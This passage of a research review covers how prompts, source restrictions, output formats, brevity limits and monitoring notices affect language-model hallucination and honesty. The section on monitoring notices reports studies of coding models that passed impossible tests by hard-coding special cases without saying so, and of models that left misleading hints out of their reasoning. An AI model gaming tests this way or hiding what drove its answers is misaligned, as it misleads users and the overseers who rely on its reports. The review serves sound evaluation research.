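The results look better when judged by whether the supplied documents support the answers. Every answer in this test was unsupported, so every abstention was correct by the operator's rule. The conservative prompt reduced the share of questions on which GPT-4o broke the rule from 60% to 39%. That is a real improvement, but 39% is still high for a government chatbot under strict instructions.

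These results suggest that adding context doesn't always make a model more willing to answer. Adding text that lacked the answer raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 2% to between 27% and 40%, whereas Joren and colleagues saw almost no change in the same model. The questions and prompts differed, and both probably matter more than whether a document is present.

An operator could use a second model to check answers against the web, but it may miss many of the remaining errors. Foo and colleagues tested this with a version of Gemini that could search. When it flagged an answer as false, it was right 99% of the time, but it accepted 59% of the answers that were mostly incorrect.

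Newer models appear to be much better at noticing that a document lacks a particular figure. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the commercial site AIMultiple updated in August 2026, asked models for a statistic that a long document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% for not inventing one, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. However, a missing statistic may be easier to notice than a missing rule surrounded by similar rules, and a model can also avoid inventing figures by declining to answer too often.

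### Real sources that don't support the claim

A model that searches the web has a better chance of finding the answer, but it also has to accurately report what it finds. Fan and colleagues designed *HALLUHARD* to test both. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another model playing the user asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

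Outside programming, a judge model extracts individual claims from the answers and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it contains the claimed content. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. For programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

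Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. To save money, they used 100 of the opening questions in each field except programming, and sampled five claims from each answer.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
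| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average rate by about 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and by half for Claude Opus 4.5. It helped most in research and medicine. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance.

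Outside programming, the test counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Its average also combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole responses in the fourth. The rates of 30% and 38% therefore don't measure how much of what the models wrote was false, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a news report on the test, describes Claude's result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases.

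For research questions, Fan and colleagues report bad references and unsupported content separately. The share of claims with references that didn't check out fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Relative to where they started, bad references fell by about 80% for both models, while unsupported content fell by 30% for GPT and 65% for Claude. In percentage points, though, unsupported content fell at least as much as bad references.

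The comparison is confusing because the two categories overlap. A source that doesn't exist can't support anything, so an invented reference normally counts as unsupported content too. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them.

| Model, research questions | Source doesn't check out | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
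|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement came from citing sources that exist. Just under half of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them, with or without search. Search halved this share for Claude Opus 4.5.

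Search made real citations more trustworthy for both models. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. But a user who only confirms that the cited paper exists would still miss most of the remaining errors. To check whether the paper supports the claim, the user has to read it.

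The difference between the models may come partly from which sources they could read in full. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, and most research papers are PDFs. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, whose full text is usually on the page. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can easily cite it for details it hasn't read. Models might therefore do considerably better when given the full text.

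Search works much better on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a benchmark in which about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. A short answer often appears word for word in a search result, whereas *HALLUHARD* requires the model to write several detailed claims and attach the right source to each.

Long conversations add a difficulty because the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers. In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared, with the model treating its own mistakes as part of the supplied text.

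In law, an unsupported citation can mislead a court. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of leading AI legal research tools. Even with search, about a third of the legal claims from both models failed a check. Both are general-purpose models using ordinary web search, so the result doesn't show how often the specialised tools fail. It does suggest that lawyers need to read the cited cases, whichever product supplied them.

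### When the document itself misleads

A model can also follow a source faithfully and still give a false answer. Wang and colleagues measured this with 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option. They wrote three short passages for every question: a correct one, a true one about the wrong date, place or entity, and a false one about the right subject. The last two point to the same wrong answer. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

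The false passage led the models to the wrong answer 75% of the time. The true but inapplicable passage did so 29% of the time, although OLMo 2 raised this average considerably by choosing the wrong answer on 73% of its questions. The other five models averaged 21%. So a passage can change a model's answer from right to wrong even when everything in the passage is true.

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the errors from inapplicable passages, which fell to 1%. Errors from false passages fell only to 21%, and the order mattered a great deal. The models chose the wrong answer 4% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38% when the false one did. Retrieval programs often list passages in order of similarity to the question, and a false passage can be just as similar as a correct one. (The passages followed the question in this test, so the effect may come from being closest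 to the question instead of being first.)

Wang and colleagues then added a strict source restriction. The models had to answer only from applicable passages, ignore outside knowledge, and abstain if the passages were missing or conflicting. These are the results when the only passage was true but inapplicable.

| Instruction | Right | Misled by the passage | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
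| Use only applicable passages | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% |

The instruction halved the errors that the passage caused, but it also removed nearly 50 right answers per 100 questions. Selective accuracy fell from about 65% to 32%, which is worse than withholding answers at random. It fell because the right answers came from the models' training, which the instruction forbade them to use. The remaining answers came mostly from cases where the model hadn't acted on the mismatch.

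The test is unfavorable to the instruction because it includes only questions the models could answer unaided. On questions they couldn't answer, the same instruction would mostly have prevented bad guesses. But the instruction also lowered accuracy, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the supplied passage was correct and applicable.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models separately whether each inapplicable passage applied to its question. The models correctly rejected only 62% of these passages, though every passage stated its date, place or subject. Even when a model had rejected a passage, it chose the passage's wrong answer 20% of the time. These were small models that answered without reasoning first, and larger ones may do better. In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a harder test, with questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. They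 chose the questions in its most difficult set so that models such as GPT-4.1 would get almost nothing right.

A source restriction gives the least protection against a document that is wrong. When Wang and colleagues supplied the false passage alone, the strict instruction lowered the share of wrong answers only from 75% to 69%. In those cases the instruction called for the wrong answer, since the passage addressed the right subject and nothing contradicted it. An operator who checks only whether answers match the documents would mark all these wrong answers as correct.

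## A model made to answer in a fixed format

A fixed format is meant to limit only how a model writes its answer, usually so that another program can read it, whereas instructions and source restrictions limit what the model may claim. But asking for a format also lowers the accuracy of many open models, mostly because it leaves them less room to reason. And if a form has no place for "unknown", even a model that would otherwise give that answer may invent one. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy on tasks with known answers. Only one of the main experiments measures hallucination directly, and none measures calibration. A test of consistency would have to repeat the same format instruction many times.

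### How a program enforces a format

The most common format is JSON, which stores information in labelled fields, such as `{"duration_minutes": 30}`. A schema lists the fields and the kind of value each can hold. An operator can describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, the program running the model works out which tokens the format allows next, gives all others a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If $p(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, then

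$$p_A(w)=\frac{p(w)}{\sum_{w'\in A}p(w')}\ \text{ for } w \text{ in } A,\qquad p_A(w)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a form asks for a customer's mood and accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed". The customer's message is blank, so the model would normally write "unknown".

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 90% | 0% |
| mixed | 6% | 60% |
| positive | 3% | 30% |
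| negative | 1% | 10% |

The form's most likely entry is now "mixed", although the model gave that answer a probability of only 6% before masking. Masking also makes the token probabilities a poor guide to confidence, because the 60% is the probability of "mixed" among only the three permitted words. Anyone estimating confidence from token probabilities should record them before masking.

Output in the required format can still contain a wrong answer. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a model that was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting. The model produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, person and topic, but set the duration to 180 minutes. Calendar software would accept the entry despite the error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

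### The cost of asking

Masking checks only the next token, so it can allow a token that leads to a dead end. Suppose a format permits two openings, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Only 1% of the model's continuations fit the format after the more likely opening, while all of them do after the other. Masking chooses the more likely opening 90% of the time, but rescaling the probabilities of whole answers that fit the format would choose it only about 8% of the time. Many researchers have therefore tried to improve the decoder.

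Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested whether the decoder was the main problem. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, to be answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each format, they compared a request in the prompt with the same request plus masking. They still looked for a solution in answers that didn't fit the format, so a missing bracket didn't automatically count as an error.

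The table gives average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks when answering freely, and the change in percentage points with a format.

| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
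| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The most direct comparison used the six open models and included the format's rules and examples in every prompt. Just asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6, even though masking raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

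The last three models in the table lost nothing when the prompt only requested a format. That suggests developers can train models to avoid the problem, though Lee and colleagues consider four closed models too few for a general conclusion. This resistance can also be limited to certain formats. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML, where it often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

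Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss in the open models. Having the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer in the required format significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Writing quality fell when the researchers asked for LaTeX, even if they removed the markup before grading, and the scratchpad did little to improve it.

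### Room to reason

A fixed format can leave a model no room to work out its answer. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o hard mathematics problems and asked for JSON with only an answer field. Accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. Adding a field for reasoning raised it to 59%.

More elaborate schemas cause other problems. Fan's largest schema required the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and several other items. Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a long prompt.

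| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's large loss came mostly from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. With an 8,192-token limit, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and extra tokens barely helped it. Fan thinks that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity. GPT-4o-mini's answers did get worse, which fits this explanation but doesn't show what happened inside the model.

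Lee and colleagues probably found no loss in Haiku because their schemas were small, with little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Haiku showed no loss with a similar schema in Fan's test either. The difficulty of the problems also matters. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed the accuracy of Fan's four main models by at most four points. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% in prose to 91.0% in JSON. That difference could be chance, since the model got ten problems right only in prose and three only in JSON.

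Small models have less ability to spare for following a format. Ray gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. In one condition Ray requested JSON in the prompt, and in another the program enforced a schema for the answer only.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objects | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
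| Right answers in valid objects | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in valid objects | 49.5% | 88.9% |

If software rejects invalid objects, a model that produces one has in effect abstained by accident. Enforcing the schema raised coverage from 61.5% to 100%, but selective accuracy, the share of accepted answers that were right, fell from about 20% to 11%. The software received almost the same number of right answers and many more wrong ones. One exception was SmolLM2, which was so bad at producing JSON unaided that enforcement improved its accuracy. In a smaller test, letting the models solve the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for the enforced answer-only schema.

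### The same prompt with and without masking

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking doesn't harm an answer if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the right answer, $y^*$, fits the format. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. Masking divides the probability of each right token by $Z_t$, so

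$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*)=\frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If "mixed" had been the right answer on the customer form, masking would have raised its probability from 6% to 60%.

The argument holds only if the right answer fits the format, which "unknown" didn't, and the reasoning is the same with and without masking. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that reasons inside an enforced JSON field. Nguyen and colleagues accept that masking the reasoning could help or hurt.

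They tested the claim on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before giving the answer in JSON. Enforcing the format alone made little difference for most models, so the researchers also tried restricting answers to exactly four letters.

| Model | Not enforced | Format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
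|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Most of the gain comes from constraining the decoder with information about the answer, rather than from using JSON itself. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and a rule requiring four letters corrected this to "oyaa". An operator who knows what a valid answer looks like can easily get this benefit.

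Some of the other gains depend on how outputs were graded. With reasoning and answer both in JSON, Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics rose from 0% to 86.7% when the program enforced the format and required a non-negative whole number. Without enforcement, the grader could parse only 0.2% of the model's outputs and counted the rest as wrong. The grader rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in a code block, though many programs would remove the wrapper.

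Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted outputs, while Nguyen and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong. This difference largely explains why masking looks slightly harmful in the first study and helpful in the second. Ray's table reports one experiment graded both ways. Enforcing the format lowered the score by 8.7 points when the grader accepted right answers in invalid objects, but by only one point when it rejected them.

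The studies also agree that making a model reason within a format can reduce accuracy much more than enforcing the format on an answer the model has already worked out. Qwen3 1.7B solved 63.4% of school mathematics problems when it reasoned inside enforced JSON, and 75.8% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in enforced JSON. For Qwen3 8B the gap was only half a point. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, which kept the prompt the same, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of three models' values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

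Ray's calendar test is harder to reconcile with this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced valid entries every time, with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the program enforced the schema. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. Since the model's output was already valid without enforcement, masking would have removed almost nothing if the prompt and permitted format were identical. More likely, the decoder allowed a narrower form of JSON than the validity check did (in spacing or field order, for instance), or something else in the software differed. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran it, so operators should test the model together with the software that runs it.

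### Forms with no place for "unknown"

A required field can remove a model's option to abstain. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the effect on hallucination by asking 13 models about public reaction to social media posts. Each post showed how many likes and replies it had but not the text of the replies, so any description of people's opinions was invented. The models answered in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in JSON that required an opinion. The study measured the share of trials in which they invented a reaction.

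| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a fixed format can cause hallucination, because it almost always admitted the lack of evidence when answering in prose. Eleven of the 13 models invented a reaction in more than half of their prose answers, so the format can't be the main cause of their errors. The 100% figures also result partly from the test's design, since a model could avoid inventing something only by breaking the format. Haiku broke it every time and Opus in 39 of 53 trials. Many programs would treat these honest refusals as a crash.

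Usman also enforced a version of the schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. This worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but not for the open models. In about 200 trials, five open models never used either option for the sentiment, the main themes or the typical reaction. An operator therefore needs to check that a model uses these options. Telling the models not to infer sentiment wasn't a reliable substitute. When the fields were required, it made no difference to four of six models, though there were only ten trials per model.

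The kind of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that had no transcript. It chose a mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but wrote in the free-text quotation field that no quote was available. The three Claude models invented nothing. When a transcript was available, all four models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals weren't just general caution.

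*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar problem in 17 earlier models when they called external software. If a user left out a detail that the software required, the models tended to make it up and call the software anyway. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) gives an example in which the software needs a person's age but the user gives only a name.

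### Instructions to be brief

A limit on length can also increase false statements. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the same 17 models questions based on satire and other misinformation, using either neutral system prompts or ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The prompts that asked for brief answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may be different now.

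Dora suggests that a model needs space to explain why a question is mistaken. One test question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A proper correction takes a few sentences, rather than the one word needed to name a country. But "No country has announced this" is also short, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. An instruction to be brief may also lead a model to accept the question's premise and name a country.

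The same instruction doesn't constrain every model equally. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60% but small models' by only 15%. A comparison of models under a brevity instruction should therefore report how long their answers were.

When a model has documents to work from, asking for more detail can make its answers less well supported by them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared three prompts on 50 questions and scored how well the supplied text supported the answers, with 1 as the best score. Answers limited to one short sentence scored 0.82, answers with no length instruction 0.86 and detailed answers 0.64. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored best, at 0.82. However, the prompts largely determined the length, so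 the adjustment removes much of the effect an operator would want to know about. A user who reads the detailed answers still sees more unsupported claims.

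## A model told that it is being watched

People tend to work more carefully and behave more acceptably when they know they are being observed, even if the task hasn't changed. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect. It may not carry over to language models. A person working alone may still wonder whether anyone is watching, but *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that if a model's prompt doesn't mention an observer, nothing in its context refers to one, whether present or absent.

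A monitoring notice is a sentence in the prompt stating that someone will record or review the model's work. Like other instructions, it adds no facts, so it could reduce errors only by making the model use the information it already has more carefully or abstain more readily. In the clearest experiment, one-sentence notices sharply reduced cheating by a coding model, but a plain rule that didn't mention monitoring worked at least as well. In another experiment, a notice hardly changed what models disclosed. A limited search found no direct test of whether notices improve calibration and only one small comparison of factual accuracy.

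### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that measures cheating. Each task asks for one function and comes with tests that the model can read and run. In the version discussed here, one test expects a wrong value, so a program that follows the task's description must fail it. Any program that passes has departed from the description, so nobody has to judge whether the pass was honest. Each model worked in a sealed container and could submit up to three times, and a separate program reran the tests on its final files.

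Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 such tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. All the false passes came from special-casing, or writing an exception into the code to fit the faulty test. In one case, Sonnet hard-coded "False" as the result for a single input, although its own exhaustive check had returned "True".

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's system prompt and reran the model on 60 of the same tasks. Ghosh also included 30 tasks in their original, solvable form to see whether honest work suffered.

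| Sentence added | False passes (of 60) | Tasks that stopped / started being false passes | Honest passes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 | 15 / 1 | 29 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 | 16 / 0 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 16 / 0 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 21 / 0 | 28 |

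Using the same tasks each time allows a paired comparison, known as McNemar's test. Tasks with the same outcome under both prompts reveal nothing about the difference between them, so the test ignores them. With the AI-reviewer notice, 16 tasks changed. If the notice had no effect, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. For $b$ changes in the more common direction and $c$ in the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

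$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 15 and 1, this gives 0.0005. Chance is an even less likely explanation for the other three sentences, since no task changed in the wrong direction.

Ghosh registered predictions for those three sentences before running them. The AI-reviewer comparison wasn't a registered prediction, but Ghosh chose the test before the results came in. The effect of "This session is recorded." also held up when Ghosh repeated the test alongside a new baseline, with 6 false passes against the baseline's 24.

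The evidence that honest work didn't suffer is weaker, because thirty solvable tasks are enough to rule out only a large loss. False passes may also have fallen partly because some runs ran out of steps, rather than because the model recognised the task as impossible and stopped. Of the 360 runs with the AI-reviewer notice, 30% reached the 30-step limit, compared with 21% of the 570 runs without it. The two groups contained different mixes of models and tasks, so the notice may not have caused the difference.

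### A watcher or a reminder of the rule

The rule against special-casing, which doesn't mention a watcher, left the fewest false passes. It left one, compared with eight for the AI-reviewer notice, a difference that chance would produce about 1.6% of the time. Its lead over the other two notices is less certain. They left six each, and with those counts the paired test can't give a probability below about 6%, whichever tasks the false passes came from. Because the rule did at least as well as every notice, an operator who can name the unwanted behaviour has little reason to mention a reviewer instead.

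This also makes it doubtful that the notices worked through anything like a fear of getting caught. "This session is recorded." mentions no reviewer or consequence, yet it worked about as well as the sentences that mention a future review. Perhaps any of these sentences makes the model more likely to follow norms of honest work it learned in training. Ghosh concludes that the data can't show whether this or an expectation of detection explains the effect. Testing an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control would have shown how much of the effect comes from adding any sentence at all.

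Only one of the 570 transcripts without the notice, and none of those with it, included a remark by the model that it was in a test. But a model may infer this without writing it down, and the interface hid the models' private reasoning.

In 16 of the 55 false passes, the model wrote the exception into its first version of the code, before running any test. Long runs of failures didn't predict cheating, so a notice that appears only after several failed attempts would often come too late.

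These results all come from one model on short programming tasks, and they measure dishonest completion rather than factual error. The model had the information it needed to see that its code didn't match the description, while a model that gives a wrong birthday may have no such information. A sentence in the prompt can therefore discourage dishonest completion without reducing factual errors.

### Disclosure when asked and unasked

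A false pass is misleading even when it involves no false statement. The program does pass the visible tests, but the user doesn't know why.

While working, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case in their 52 false passes, and usually wrote no visible text. Haiku mentioned it in two of its three. After each run, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report to the user on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. In one, the model explained that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Nine of the 55 reports came from runs with the AI-reviewer notice, so the models disclosed the special case when asked, with or without the notice.

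An operator therefore seems likely to learn more by asking for a report than by announcing a review. But the question invites disclosure, and a model might say less in a report to someone it had been trained to please.

An earlier pilot with Qwen3.5-4B, a small local model, also suggests that asking for the information directly helps. When the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the model to report if they couldn't all pass, it reported that the task wasn't done in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to report this, it did so in 8 of 12 runs. In the other four, it claimed to have finished but disclosed the problem.

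### Notices and misleading hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that telling models they were being monitored had almost no effect on whether they disclosed what influenced their answers. The experiment added hints to multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, each pointing to a wrong answer, and asked 11 models to reason step by step. Some hints looked like technical labels marking an option as verified, and others stated that a user who was usually right favoured it. The notice told the model that its reasoning was being monitored for research and asked it to make its written reasoning reflect how it reached the answer.

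Models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials without the notice and 21.8% of 1,911 trials with it, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The effect may vary by model, since the rate rose from 7% to 15% for Claude Opus 4 and fell from 2% to 0.5% for GPT-5.2, but models did not generally mention the hint more often when given the notice.

A third prompt told models to look for hints and report them. A smaller experiment with 660 trials also measured accuracy under all three prompts.

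| | No notice | Notice | Told to report hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, main experiment | 20.7% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Mentioned the hint, smaller experiment | 51.4% | 45.9% | 86.4% |
| Answered correctly, smaller experiment | 43.6% | 44.1% | 27.7% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer, smaller experiment | 29.5% | 35.0% | 53.2% |

The explicit instruction made models report hints much more often, but it also made them follow hints more often. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. Models told to look for a hint also reported one in 68% of trials that had none.

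These rates are less reliable because a program counted any response containing words such as "hint", "metadata" or "notice" as mentioning the hint. A response that correctly said "I notice no hints" would therefore count as mentioning one. This could inflate both the 100% and the 68%, and Mehta didn't check the program against human judgments. The figures for accuracy and for following the hint don't depend on this word search.

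After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed a hint. In trials without the notice, the model said yes 99% of the time. Mehta calls its failure to mention the hint in its answers deliberate omission, but the evidence doesn't support that strong a claim. The question itself suggests that there was a hint, so the model may say yes without having noticed one. A model may also leave out a hint because it didn't affect the answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and didn't mention a label marking another option as verified.

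The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. It reports 317 trials in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied noticing it, but its confirmation rates allow only about 33 such denials. The contrast between silence and later admission resembles the one in *Truthgate*, but Ghosh's version is more convincing because a person checked the labels.

The two experiments also differ in what the notice had to achieve. Ghosh's notices had to stop a recognisable kind of cheating, while Mehta's notice had to prompt the model to mention something that a normal exam answer wouldn't include. The general request for accurate reasoning in Mehta's notice didn't identify the hint as relevant.

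### Promised rewards and stated stakes

Mehta also tried stronger wordings, with 220 trials for each. In these trials, models mentioned the hint 33.2% of the time with the ordinary notice, 30.5% when the notice named a safety researcher as the reviewer, 37.3% when it promised higher ratings for transparent answers, and 39.1% when it warned that hidden influences would be flagged. Combining all the wordings gave 39.5%. Mehta recommends the warning as a compromise, but with so few trials, a difference as large as the biggest gain over the ordinary notice would arise by chance about one time in six.

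Ghosh's pilot also tested whether higher stakes affect what the model reports. Twelve runs did not ask the model to report failure, and in six of them the prompt added that reporting the task as not done would block a software release. The model claimed to have finished in two of these six runs and in two of the other six. With so few runs, the test could miss even a large effect.

Both tests concern what a model discloses, so they can't show whether offering it a tip, threatening it or telling it that a question is important makes its answer more likely to be true.

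### Changes in style and confidence

Telling a model that it is being watched may change the style of its answers more than the claims in them. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 20 debates under each of five descriptions of the setting. To measure variety of vocabulary, they divided the number of different words by the total number of words, then calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

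| Description in the prompt | Rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Monitoring, with no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but aren't monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The title overstates these results. After correction for the number of comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between the top and bottom rows. The differences between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, and between human and automated monitors, could be due to chance. Messages were reliably longer only when the prompt described an audience that wasn't monitoring, and the increase was about 3%.

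Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a second run whose averages matched the first to within half a percentage point. Averages from 20 debates with this much variation would normally differ by much more, so the repeat adds less support than it seems to.

When the researchers read the messages, the arguments seemed to have stayed much the same while the presentation changed. Monitored debates contained more numbered points and bold headings. This could matter to a user who takes an orderly answer for a reliable one, but the experiment did not measure factual accuracy.

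Sentences that praise or criticise a model can also make it sound more certain. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed short remarks before questions from eight tasks and asked three small open base models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Some remarks praised the model, such as "Your last answer was perfect", some criticised it by saying its earlier responses were wrong, and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

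| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to report the probabilities faithfully | 8.40 | 0.22 |

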